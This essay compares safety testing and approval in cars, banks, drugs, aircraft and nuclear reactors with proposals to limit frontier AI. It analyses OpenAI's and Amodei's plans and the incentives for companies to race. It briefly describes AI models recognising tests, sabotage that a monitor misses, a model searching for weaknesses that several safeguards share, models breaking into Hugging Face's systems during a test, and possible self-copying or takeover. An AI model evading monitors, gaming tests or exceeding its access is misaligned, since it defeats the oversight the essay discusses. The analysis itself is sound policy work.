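The 2011 test was better in several ways. It used a stricter definition of capital, and the authority published enough detail about each bank for outside analysts to substitute their own assumptions about Greece. The test also changed banks' behaviour. They raised about €50 billion in the first four months of the year, before the results came out, and without that money 20 banks would have failed instead of eight.

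Even so, the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed comfortably in July, with a projected ratio of 10.4%. By October it needed a rescue, and governments agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing. Dexia had paid for long-term assets with short-term loans, which its lenders stopped renewing. The test measured whether a bank had enough capital, but not whether it could keep borrowing. Bankia's parent company in Spain passed narrowly and needed a rescue the following May. In December 2011 the authority valued government bonds at market prices, raised the pass mark to 9% and found a shortfall of €115 billion. Much of the increase from €2.5 billion came from the higher pass mark, but the authority was also now counting the losses investors had feared all along.

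European supervisors had a reason to avoid harsh assumptions. They had no common fund to recapitalize banks that failed the test, and some governments were too weak financially to help their own banks, so an honest result could have started the panic that the test was meant to prevent. American regulators could report that more than half of the banks needed capital with less risk of panic, because they had also arranged where the capital would come from.

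### Which of these conditions AI testing meets

Anyone can buy access to a released AI model and test it, much as IIHS buys a car. But when a company uses a model only internally, the company decides who gets access and for how long. Apollo Research, for instance, had only three days with Astra. Some proposals would address this gap by stationing outside examiners inside AI companies, as regulators do at large banks.

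AI researchers replace their tests far more often than IIHS does, but usually only because models already score near the maximum on the old ones. IIHS chose the small-overlap test by studying who was still dying in cars with top ratings. An AI developer can do something similar by turning each failure in real use into a new test, as OpenAI did with its model for long tasks. The passenger side of the RAV4 is also a good reason to hold back some variants of every safety test, because developers will fix what testers measure even if they don't intend to cheat.

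Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the test, whereas AI models can learn to recognise one without anybody intending it. The remedy in both cases is to measure behaviour in ordinary use, and AI companies have enough data to do this for common failures. If one model seriously misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 tasks and another in 1 in 2,000, comparing about 47,000 real tasks from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could then check whether the model with the better test scores also behaved better, as Kahane did with cars. They would still need a reliable way to spot misbehaviour, which is harder to identify than a car crash.

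A test can't be checked against a catastrophe that has never happened. In this respect, limits on the most capable AI are more like bank stress tests than crash tests, because financial crises are also rare and the next one may start somewhere the test doesn't cover. IIHS could learn from thousands of deaths a year, and no single crash threatened the whole country. The people who set a limit for AI have to get more of it right beforehand, and they can learn only from smaller incidents and near misses.

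AI testing probably lags furthest behind car and bank testing in its remedies for a failed test. A developer whose monitor misses too much sabotage can build a better one, as the makers of Larch did, but a developer that reaches a limit on general capability may have no known fix and have to wait. An official who can only approve the model or stop a trillion-dollar company will be under the same pressure as the European bank supervisors of 2010, and may choose assumptions that let every company pass.

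## Approval tests for drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors

Companies need a regulator's approval before they can sell a new medicine or airliner or operate a nuclear reactor. By contrast, American carmakers certify their own cars, and supervisors test banks that are already operating. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants AI to need approval first too. According to Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, he wrote in June 2026 that frontier models, "like airplanes", should have to pass technical tests before release. Goel reports in *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants AI regulated like aviation and pharma* that Amodei also compared AI with medicines and suggested that it might come to resemble nuclear materials. *Certified Safe* (2024) had already argued for considering approval rules for frontier AI, though it listed groundwork that governments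 should do first.

### Drug trials and the measure of success

After experiments on cells and animals, a drug company tests a new compound on people in phases. In phase 1, it gives the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, researchers give it to up to a few hundred patients and look for signs that it works. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients randomly assigned to groups. If the results satisfy the regulator, which in America is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the drug goes on sale, and phase 4 studies look for rarer harms. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter phase 1 never reach the market.

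Before phase 3 starts, the researchers have to name the outcome that will decide whether the drug has worked, because if they make many comparisons, one may look significant by chance. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a trial in which 48 patients with suspected heart attacks received lorcainide, a drug against irregular heartbeats (arrhythmias), and 47 others received a placebo. The researchers made 48 comparisons between the groups' heart recordings. If the drug had done nothing and the comparisons were independent, there would have been a 38% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁸) that at least one would be significant at the 1% level. Five were, so lorcainide probably did steady the heartbeat. Among the patients recorded in the sixth week, 8% of those on the drug had severe arrhythmias, compared with 38% of those on placebo.

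In a 1980 trial of lorcainide, a drug for arrhythmia, nine patients on the drug died, compared with one on placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide treated arrhythmia effectively and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival. They did not publish the trial until 1993, because the manufacturer had dropped the drug for commercial reasons.

Trials seem to find benefits much less often when researchers must name the main outcome in advance. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed 55 large trials funded by America's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome publicly. Better standard care may also have made it harder to show that new treatments help, but it is unlikely to explain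 the whole fall.

### The heart drugs that worked on the wrong measure

Trials that measure deaths are slow and expensive. If 3% of patients die each year, a trial must follow about 3,800 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2%. Researchers therefore often use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that replaces the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure instead of strokes or tumour size instead of survival.

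In the 1980s doctors had a good reason to use extra heartbeats as a surrogate for sudden death. A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats, which can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm (*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*). Several drugs suppressed the extra beats. The FDA approved one of them, flecainide, in 1985 for a more serious arrhythmia (*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*). Doctors also gave such drugs to people who had only extra beats after a heart attack.

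The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. Every patient first took a drug openly, and the researchers then randomly assigned only those whose extra beats it suppressed to a drug or a placebo. The surrogate had therefore already improved in everyone who entered the main trial. In 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals, after an average of ten months.

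| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.4, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Fainting and non-fatal rhythm problems were about equally common in both groups, so these milder warning signs would not have revealed the danger. The researchers could not explain why the drugs killed people. They continued testing a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped that part of the trial, also because of excess deaths (Veeva, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

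Howick uses the CAST case to argue that statistics from trials should outweigh reasoning about how a drug works. Holman replies that drug companies' financial interests had distorted the earlier evidence, so the case can't settle which kind of evidence is better. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* objects that doctors afterwards avoided flecainide and similar drugs in kinds of heart disease that CAST never studied. Trials that count deaths can also lead doctors to adopt a treatment. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* attributes the widespread use of beta-blockers in heart failure to unexpected trial results.

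Most AI safety scores are surrogates in this sense. A model's refusal rate or audit record is plausibly connected to the risk of catastrophe, as extra heartbeats were to sudden death, but nobody can run a trial like CAST to check that connection.

### Approving first and checking later

The AIDS epidemic made it hard to defend withholding drugs until full trials were finished. In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious disease go on sale based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint while the company runs a confirmatory trial. Accelerated approval gave patients some very good drugs early, including imatinib for a form of leukaemia.

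Accelerated approval has a mixed record for cancer drugs. In 2024 Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported in JAMA on 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that 20 of them (43%) helped patients live longer or better. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, often relying on another surrogate measure. Companies had withdrawn ten, and the other seven were still unresolved.

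A product can stay on the market for years after a bad trial result. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer resisted withdrawing the drug, and it stayed on the market until 2023. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. An AI regulator that provisionally approved a model would need a similar power and would have to act much faster than the FDA did with Makena.

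### The one-in-a-billion target for aircraft

Aviation regulators set a safety target and ask manufacturers to argue that the design meets it, because they can't wait for aircraft to crash in a trial. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from America's Federal Aviation Administration, defines a catastrophic failure as one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such failure should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

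The number goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to failures of the aircraft's systems. They wanted Concorde to do better than that, and they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 different ways to fail catastrophically. Dividing the allowance equally gives

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

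The number was calculated entirely from round estimates, but the FAA has kept it because aircraft designed using it have proved acceptably safe in service. No AI threshold has yet been confirmed in this way.

Nobody could establish such a rate by flying, because the 3/n rule would require three billion flight hours without a failure. That would take 1,000 aircraft, flying day and night, about 340 years. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would come after 114 years on average.

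Engineers instead test the parts and calculate the probability of an accident. A manufacturer can show that a sensor fails no more than once in 100,000 hours by running 1,000 of them for 300 hours without a failure. If an accident requires two such sensors to fail independently in the same hour, its probability is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in ten billion. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it seems, and that engineers look for anything that could disable both parts at once.

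This method works poorly for software. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are present from the beginning but cause failures only when certain inputs trigger them. Butler and Finelli examined testing a program, fixing each bug and extrapolating the falling failure rate. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Engineers also can't assume that two separately written programs will fail independently, since programmers may make the same mistakes. Regulators therefore rely heavily on how the company specifies, writes and checks its software.

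### How the 737 MAX passed

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high. To counter this, it added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS could activate when just one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air gave a high reading.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how Boeing assessed the risk of MCAS, an automatic flight-control function on the 737 MAX. Boeing rated unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it promptly. That rating allows such a failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could bring down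 the aircraft.

Boeing had pilots respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the movement of the tail. It left out the faulty sensor that might cause the movement and the other alarms the same fault would set off. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air crew faced a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings while MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. All 189 people on board died. Another 157 died on an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March.

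On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, a different crew faced the same fault and landed safely after switching off the motor that moved the tail. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed on all three flights and did not match Boeing's assumptions. The calculated crash rate depends heavily on those responses. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and one crew in ten can't handle the failure, the aircraft crashes once in a million hours, 1,000 times the target rate. The FAA's guidance still treats numerical estimates of crew error as infeasible.

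The FAA might have caught the mistake, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel, examined the certification in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It considered such delegation normal, and safe with adequate oversight, but concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds during development without consistently updating the safety documents. The MAX also counted as a change to an aircraft first certified in 1967, so some parts only had to meet older rules. The certification process handled individual changes well enough but not their combined effect. An AI company could create the same gap by presenting each new model as a small update to one that a regulator had already approved.

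DOT OIG, the Transportation Department's internal watchdog, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA still seriously misunderstood MCAS. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already reminded pilots of the emergency procedure, and it let the aircraft keep flying until the second crash. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during the later recertification.

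AI safety cases also depend on people responding to alarms. In September 2026, OpenAI's staff took over two hours to act on one. A test of the human response should include tired staff, several alerts at once and a misleading explanation from the model.

### Fault trees for reactors

Nuclear engineers estimate the danger of a whole plant with probabilistic risk assessment, which a team led by Norman Rasmussen first applied on a large scale in 1975. The engineers list events that could start an accident, then work out which safety systems would have to fail for the core to melt. A fault tree breaks each system's failure down into simpler ones. They add the probabilities of these faults when any one of them is enough to cause the failure, provided the probabilities are small, and multiply them when several independent faults must occur together.

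Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply 0.03 times a year. It has two emergency generators, each with a 1% chance of failing to start and a 1% chance of stopping too soon, so each fails about 2% of the time. If both fail, a battery-controlled pump can cool the core for some hours, and there is a 10% chance that power doesn't return in time. The frequency of core damage is

0.03 × (0.02 × 0.02) × 0.1 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year

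Two identical generators may both fail from the same cause, such as contaminated fuel or a badly trained mechanic. If 5% of each generator's failures come from such a cause, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0014.

| Assumptions | Core damage per million reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Two generators that fail independently | 1.2 |
| Two generators, with 5% of failures shared | 4.1 |
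| Three generators, with 5% of failures shared | 3.0 |
| Two generators with shared failures, plus a flood once in 1,000 years that disables all cooling | about 1,000 |

Adding a third generator hardly helps, because the shared causes of failure remain. Leaving the flood out of the calculation makes the plant look about 250 times safer than it is, even if every other number is right.

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted goals that such estimates can be compared with. For people living near a plant, plant accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the existing risk of sudden accidental death, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the existing risk of fatal cancer. If about 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, the first goal allows a yearly risk of 5 in 10 million from plant accidents. For everyday decisions, the NRC also uses a limit of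 about one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years. The plant in the example would exceed that limit tenfold because of the flood.

These goals cover deaths but not evacuation or lost land. The accident at Fukushima killed nobody through acute radiation sickness, yet more than 150,000 people left their homes. A plant can therefore come close to meeting the goals and still be able to have an accident that most people would call a disaster. A risk threshold for AI that counted only deaths would similarly leave out other serious harms.

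### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

American regulators had focused on the sudden break of a large pipe. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. Critics rightly objected that the team had understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had been signaled to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

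The accident supported the study's concern about small leaks, but it also exposed a weakness in the method. Analysts had mainly considered operators who failed to take necessary actions, while these operators had turned down a working safety system. The same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the cooling. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at low power, but nobody made sure that operators at similar plants learned from the incident.

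The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had plenty of backup equipment. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off its outside power, and the backup generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant, which was prepared for less than half that height. The water flooded generators and electrical equipment, many of them in basements. Five of the six reactors lost all mains and generator power, and three cores melted. The sixth reactor's air-cooled generator kept working and also supplied the fifth, which helped to save both reactors. They were shut down for inspection at the time but still contained fuel. The plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that waves could exceed 15 metres but had treated the figure as hypothetical, so better calculations alone would not have prevented the accident.

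Worldwide, three major accidents have destroyed five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the American limit of one in 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect two. The accidents are too few, and designs such as Chernobyl's and Three Mile Island's too different, to show that the limit is wrong. But they are evidence against estimates that put the risk at typical plants ten or a hundred times lower.

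### What approval costs

Slow approval can do harm. If a new drug would save 5,000 lives a year, each year of delay means 5,000 deaths that the drug would have prevented, and nobody can identify the victims. Officials are more likely to be blamed for approving a drug that kills identifiable patients, so they have reason to be too cautious. But caution sometimes prevents great harm. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for better evidence on thalidomide, and the United States largely avoided a drug that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies elsewhere.

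Reactor licensing can be too slow to keep up with changes in design. NuScale, an American company developing small reactors, spent over $500 million preparing its first application and submitted it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at the end of 2016. The NRC completed certification in January 2023. By then, NuScale wanted to sell a more powerful version, which the NRC approved separately in 2025. Delays like this can keep coal and gas plants running for longer, though high construction costs have also held back nuclear power. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

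Regulators can avoid some delay without accepting weaker evidence. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the American public less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, following trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. Companies overlapped the trial phases, and governments paid for factories before they knew the results. An AI regulator could likewise pay to develop difficult tests before a model exists and keep examiners on call. It would have to move faster than aircraft regulators, who took nearly five years to certify the 737 MAX after receiving the application. AI time horizons could double about 14 times in that period.

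### Where frontier AI differs

| | Stable design | Known ways of failing | Usable record of outcomes | Harm during development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | The molecule stays the same | Often only partly known | Trials, then experience with patients | Mostly limited to volunteers |
| Airliner | Changes need approval | Well known for parts, less so for software and crews | Millions of flights | Mostly limited to test crews |
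| Reactor | Changes slowly at each plant | Well known for equipment, less so for people and shared causes | Few accidents, many smaller faults | Limited before fuel goes in |
| Frontier AI | Models and tools change within months | Poorly understood | Plentiful for common failures, absent for catastrophe | Possible, including outside the company |

Test results stay useful as long as the product doesn't change. According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA has approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, but a device that reads one kind of scan does a narrow job, and doctors can check its results. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a powerful AI system may combine several models with other software, and that its abilities depend partly on how much computing it uses. They would regulate the large developers instead of individual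 models. That would cover a company's security and how it handles incidents, even as its models change, but somebody would still have to decide whether a particular new model was safe to use.

Drug regulators can approve a medicine without fully knowing how it works, because they can see what happens to thousands of patients who take it. Reactor engineers have few disasters to learn from, but they can estimate the risk of one from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. A regulator assessing the risk of catastrophic failures from frontier AI would have neither kind of evidence. Researchers can't measure the failure rate of each artificial neuron and combine the results into a risk for the whole model.

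AI developers can draw a fault tree for the safeguards around a model, such as the monitor, the isolated network and the staff who respond to alerts. This would be especially useful for finding causes that could disable several safeguards at once. The model itself is one such cause, because a capable model could search for a weakness that several safeguards share, unlike the tsunami, which reached Fukushima's basements by chance. Multiplying the safeguards' separate failure rates would then make the system look much safer than it was.

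Release is also too late for the first approval, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals would let authorities block training as well as deployment. Drug regulation is a closer precedent for early approval than aircraft certification. In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission before phase 1, when it knows least about the drug, and that permission covers a small experiment with a stated dose and rules for stopping. An AI developer could similarly get permission to run a new model on an isolated network, then to let a few staff use it, and only later to use it for research across the company. The comparison is imperfect, because a drug trial can't spread beyond its volunteers the way a model might copy itself to other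 computers.

Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and compares this wait to a reactor's control rod, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Control rods absorb neutrons, and with enough of them in place each generation of fissions is smaller than the last, so the reaction dies out. A waiting period only adds time between generations of AI. If each generation took six months to build, the wait would stretch the cycle to eight or nine months, but each generation could improve on the last by as much as before. Amodei's proposal would let regulators extend the wait, which would make it more like a control rod if they could tell from their tests when to extend it.

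## Who would set, check and enforce a shared limit

Aircraft and drug regulators can refuse approval because the law gives them that power. If AI companies only agreed on a limit among themselves, nobody could enforce it, and each would have a commercial reason to break it.

### Why companies might race past a limit they want

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, lead the field, and each can keep to an agreed limit or race past it. The table gives invented values, in billions of dollars, for each outcome, with Alder's first.

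| | Birch keeps to the limit | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps to the limit | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| Alder races | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Alder and Birch face a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. But if Birch keeps to the limit, Alder gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back, and if Birch races, Alder gets 3 by racing and 1 by holding back. Alder therefore does better by racing whatever Birch does. The same is true of Birch, so both race and end up with 3.

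Inspections and penalties can change the result. Let q be the chance of catching a company that races, and F the penalty. Racing gains a company 2 billion whatever its rival does, so holding back pays when

q × F > 2

A penalty above $2.5 billion is enough if the chance of detection is 80%, but it has to exceed $20 billion if the chance is 10%. A power to block the model can work better than a fine because it removes much of the gain.

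Fast detection helps even without a penalty, because the rival can respond. Treat the figures as monthly payoffs over a year, and suppose that Alder races in secret for k months before Birch finds out and races too. Alder's total is

8k + 3(12 − k) = 36 + 5k

Alder would have earned 72 from twelve months of mutual restraint, so it comes out ahead by racing only if it can hide the racing for more than about seven months. This assumes that a lead of a few months doesn't decide the contest. If Alder expected its next model to put it permanently ahead, it would have little reason to fear Birch's response.

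False alarms can also destroy an agreement. If a monthly check wrongly flags an honest company 5% of the time, two honest companies have only a 29% chance (0.95²⁴) of going a year without a false alarm.

The incentives change if companies believe that racing is dangerous for themselves. Paul Christiano, who headed safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. Suppose Alder and Birch both believe that if either of them races, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. Racing alone is then worth 4 instead of 8, less than the 6 each gets if both hold back. But if Alder thinks Birch will race anyway, Alder still prefers racing (1.5) to holding back (0.5). In this version, proof of what the other company is doing may be enough to keep both within the limit. OpenAI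 complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

Full compliance becomes less likely as more companies are involved. If each of five companies independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is only 77%. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk. Amodei concludes that the law must require compliance.

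### What OpenAI and Amodei propose

OpenAI's statement of 30 November, by its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, proposes evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. It also says developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the measure, and suggests that the first condition focus on monitorability. It wants standards that allow for different technical approaches, and concedes that interpreting them will take some judgement.

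The statement doesn't specify the level of the limit, who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for exceeding it. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta reports that Altman acknowledged on X that the details would matter a lot. Without a checker or a penalty, the proposal would not change Alder and Birch's situation unless they already trusted each other. Publishing OpenAI's own perplexity figures is a step towards that trust, but a small one while outsiders can't check them.

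On the same day, Amodei published five principles for legislation:

- Developers would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
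- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.
- Developers could not go beyond certain levels of capability without matching progress in safety and security.

Amodei says who would check the limit and what would follow a breach, but he leaves a qualified agency to set the levels. He also wants a defined administrative process for blocking a model, so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. The law would still have to define "unacceptable" risk and the standard of proof.

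If each model needed its predecessor's help, a 90-day waiting period would limit development to about four generations a year, and a 60-day period to about six, even if AI cut the building time almost to nothing. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objects that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is right about the waiting period, since four generations a year could be far faster than today's pace. The fifth principle could stop the acceleration, but only if the agency set the levels low enough.

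The waiting period also depends on what counts as "significantly" more capable. If the law required a wait after a gain of ten points on Epoch's index, a company could gain 18 points in three six-point steps without waiting. To prevent this, regulators could compare each model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

### Slowing down now or prohibiting superintelligence

Christiano thinks developers should probably start slowing down before any new threshold, and continue until security, governance and risk management are good enough for them to stop when it matters most. In his Hinton Lectures in November, he argued that the risk of an AI takeover is high within three years and that there is some risk within six to twelve months. He admits that nobody has a quantitative model or comparable past events from which to calculate the probability. He considers the problem urgent because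 AI has begun to automate AI research, so capabilities may soon improve much faster. He also calls for transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination.

A threshold rule can be triggered too late to build the means of enforcing it. If inspectors need six months to set up and models become dangerous four months after reaching the threshold, an agreement that starts recruiting inspectors at the threshold will fail. Governments could test readiness with drills, for instance by ordering every frontier developer, without notice, to halt a training run and timing how long each takes. OpenAI needed about two and a half hours to stop the run involved in its September incident.

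Supporters of prohibition want to reverse the burden of proof. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 petition calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. It doesn't say who would decide that a consensus exists. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 by introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

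One argument for a ban, made by Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, is that case-by-case regulation will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future. But a ban also requires measurement, because regulators would have to stop development before a system surpasses humanity. Even if they left a very wide margin, which would make errors in the measure less dangerous, they would have to choose a level of computing power, perplexity or test performance at which to stop.

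Amodei rejects a pause partly because he worries about authoritarian states, so Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, he and those who favor prohibition disagree largely about verification. If he wouldn't, they disagree about whether the benefits of advanced AI justify the remaining danger.

Members of Congress have proposed other designs. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Frontier Act Is Congress's Best*. Representative Sam Liccardo, in *AI doesn't need regulator, it needs referee*, proposes rewarding companies that meet the industry's best practice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing agency, would decide what counts as best practice.

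| Proposal | Measure | Condition | Checker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Perplexity and other evaluations | Sufficient safeguards, with monitorability first | Not named | Not named |
| Amodei | Capability levels that an agency would set | Matching safety and security | Government or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators | Government can block training, use or release |
| Future of Life Institute | Whether AI can outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Scientific consensus and public support | Not named | Prohibition until both exist |
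| FRONTIER Act | The company's own safety framework and practices | Acceptable reduction of catastrophic risk | Licensed auditor that the developer chooses | Report to the Commerce Department every six months |
| Liccardo | Industry best practice | Meeting or exceeding it | CAISI | Protection from some lawsuits under state law |

### Regulatory capture, lost benefits and foreign rivals

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture (rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control). Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes his argument that large developers can absorb the fixed costs but the makers of many small custom models can't. Exemptions based on size would address much of this problem. The FRONTIER Act's audits would apply only to developers that, over three years, earned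 more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on development. A $10 million audit would add at most 0.1% to that spending. The same audit would cost a startup with $50 million in revenue a fifth of that revenue, but the startup would be exempt.

Other critics fear that companies will use their influence to weaken the rules. Westover and Sheffield warn that developers could continue dangerous work with official approval. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked much of Amodei's essay but noted that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock will judge Anthropic by whether it publicly supports a strong federal bill based on the essay.

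Amodei's plan includes some protection against weak federal rules. States could impose stricter ones in most areas, and people harmed by an approved model could still sue a developer that had failed to take reasonable care. Liccardo's proposal would instead protect companies that met CAISI's standard from state liability for that kind of risk. This would give them a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to lobby for an easy standard. CAISI would raise the standard as practice improved, but if every company's monitoring was poor, matching the best wouldn't make a model safe.

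The regulator could also abuse its power. Freedom Bunker reports Le Pogam's objection that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but never how to restrain the officials who could shut it down. Published reasons, time limits and a right of appeal would make abuse harder. But appeals have to be quick, and the restriction has to stay in force until they are decided, or a company could keep training a dangerous model for months during the appeal.

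Fist and Khan, researchers at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, point out in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that slower progress would also delay benefits such as cures for diseases. They propose preparing the means of slowing down now and deciding later whether to use them. They think good preparation might even let AI progress and spread faster than it does today. This is a good case for funding tests and inspectors, which would be useful even if the danger proves smaller than expected, but it doesn't settle when to slow down.

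A rough calculation can help decide whether to delay AI. If AI would bring equal benefits every year for 50 years, a one-year delay would lose about 2% of them. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of losing everything by more than two percentage points. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. However, the calculation depends on the size of that reduction, which nobody has measured. People who died during the delay would also miss the benefits.

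Foreign competition limits how long one country can slow down alone. In his essay, Amodei estimated that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If American developers delayed each generation of models by two or three months and Chinese developers kept up the previous American pace, a six-month lead would be gone in two or three generations and a twelve-month lead in four to six.

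In response, Amodei proposes slowing China down as well by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres and protecting American models from theft. Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation (training one model on another's outputs), so slower progress in American models may slow them too. These measures could make a pause of some months feasible. They would support a long pause less well, because China would have a strong incentive to develop its own chips and may be less willing to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back.

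### What the law requires

No country had a law specific to superintelligence in October 2026, though more general AI laws placed duties on frontier developers, according to *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026). Britain's AI minister claimed that his country had effectively banned superintelligence anyway, because Britain lacks the necessary energy and data centres and because copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

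| Rule | Main duties | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the most capable models, reduce their serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model |
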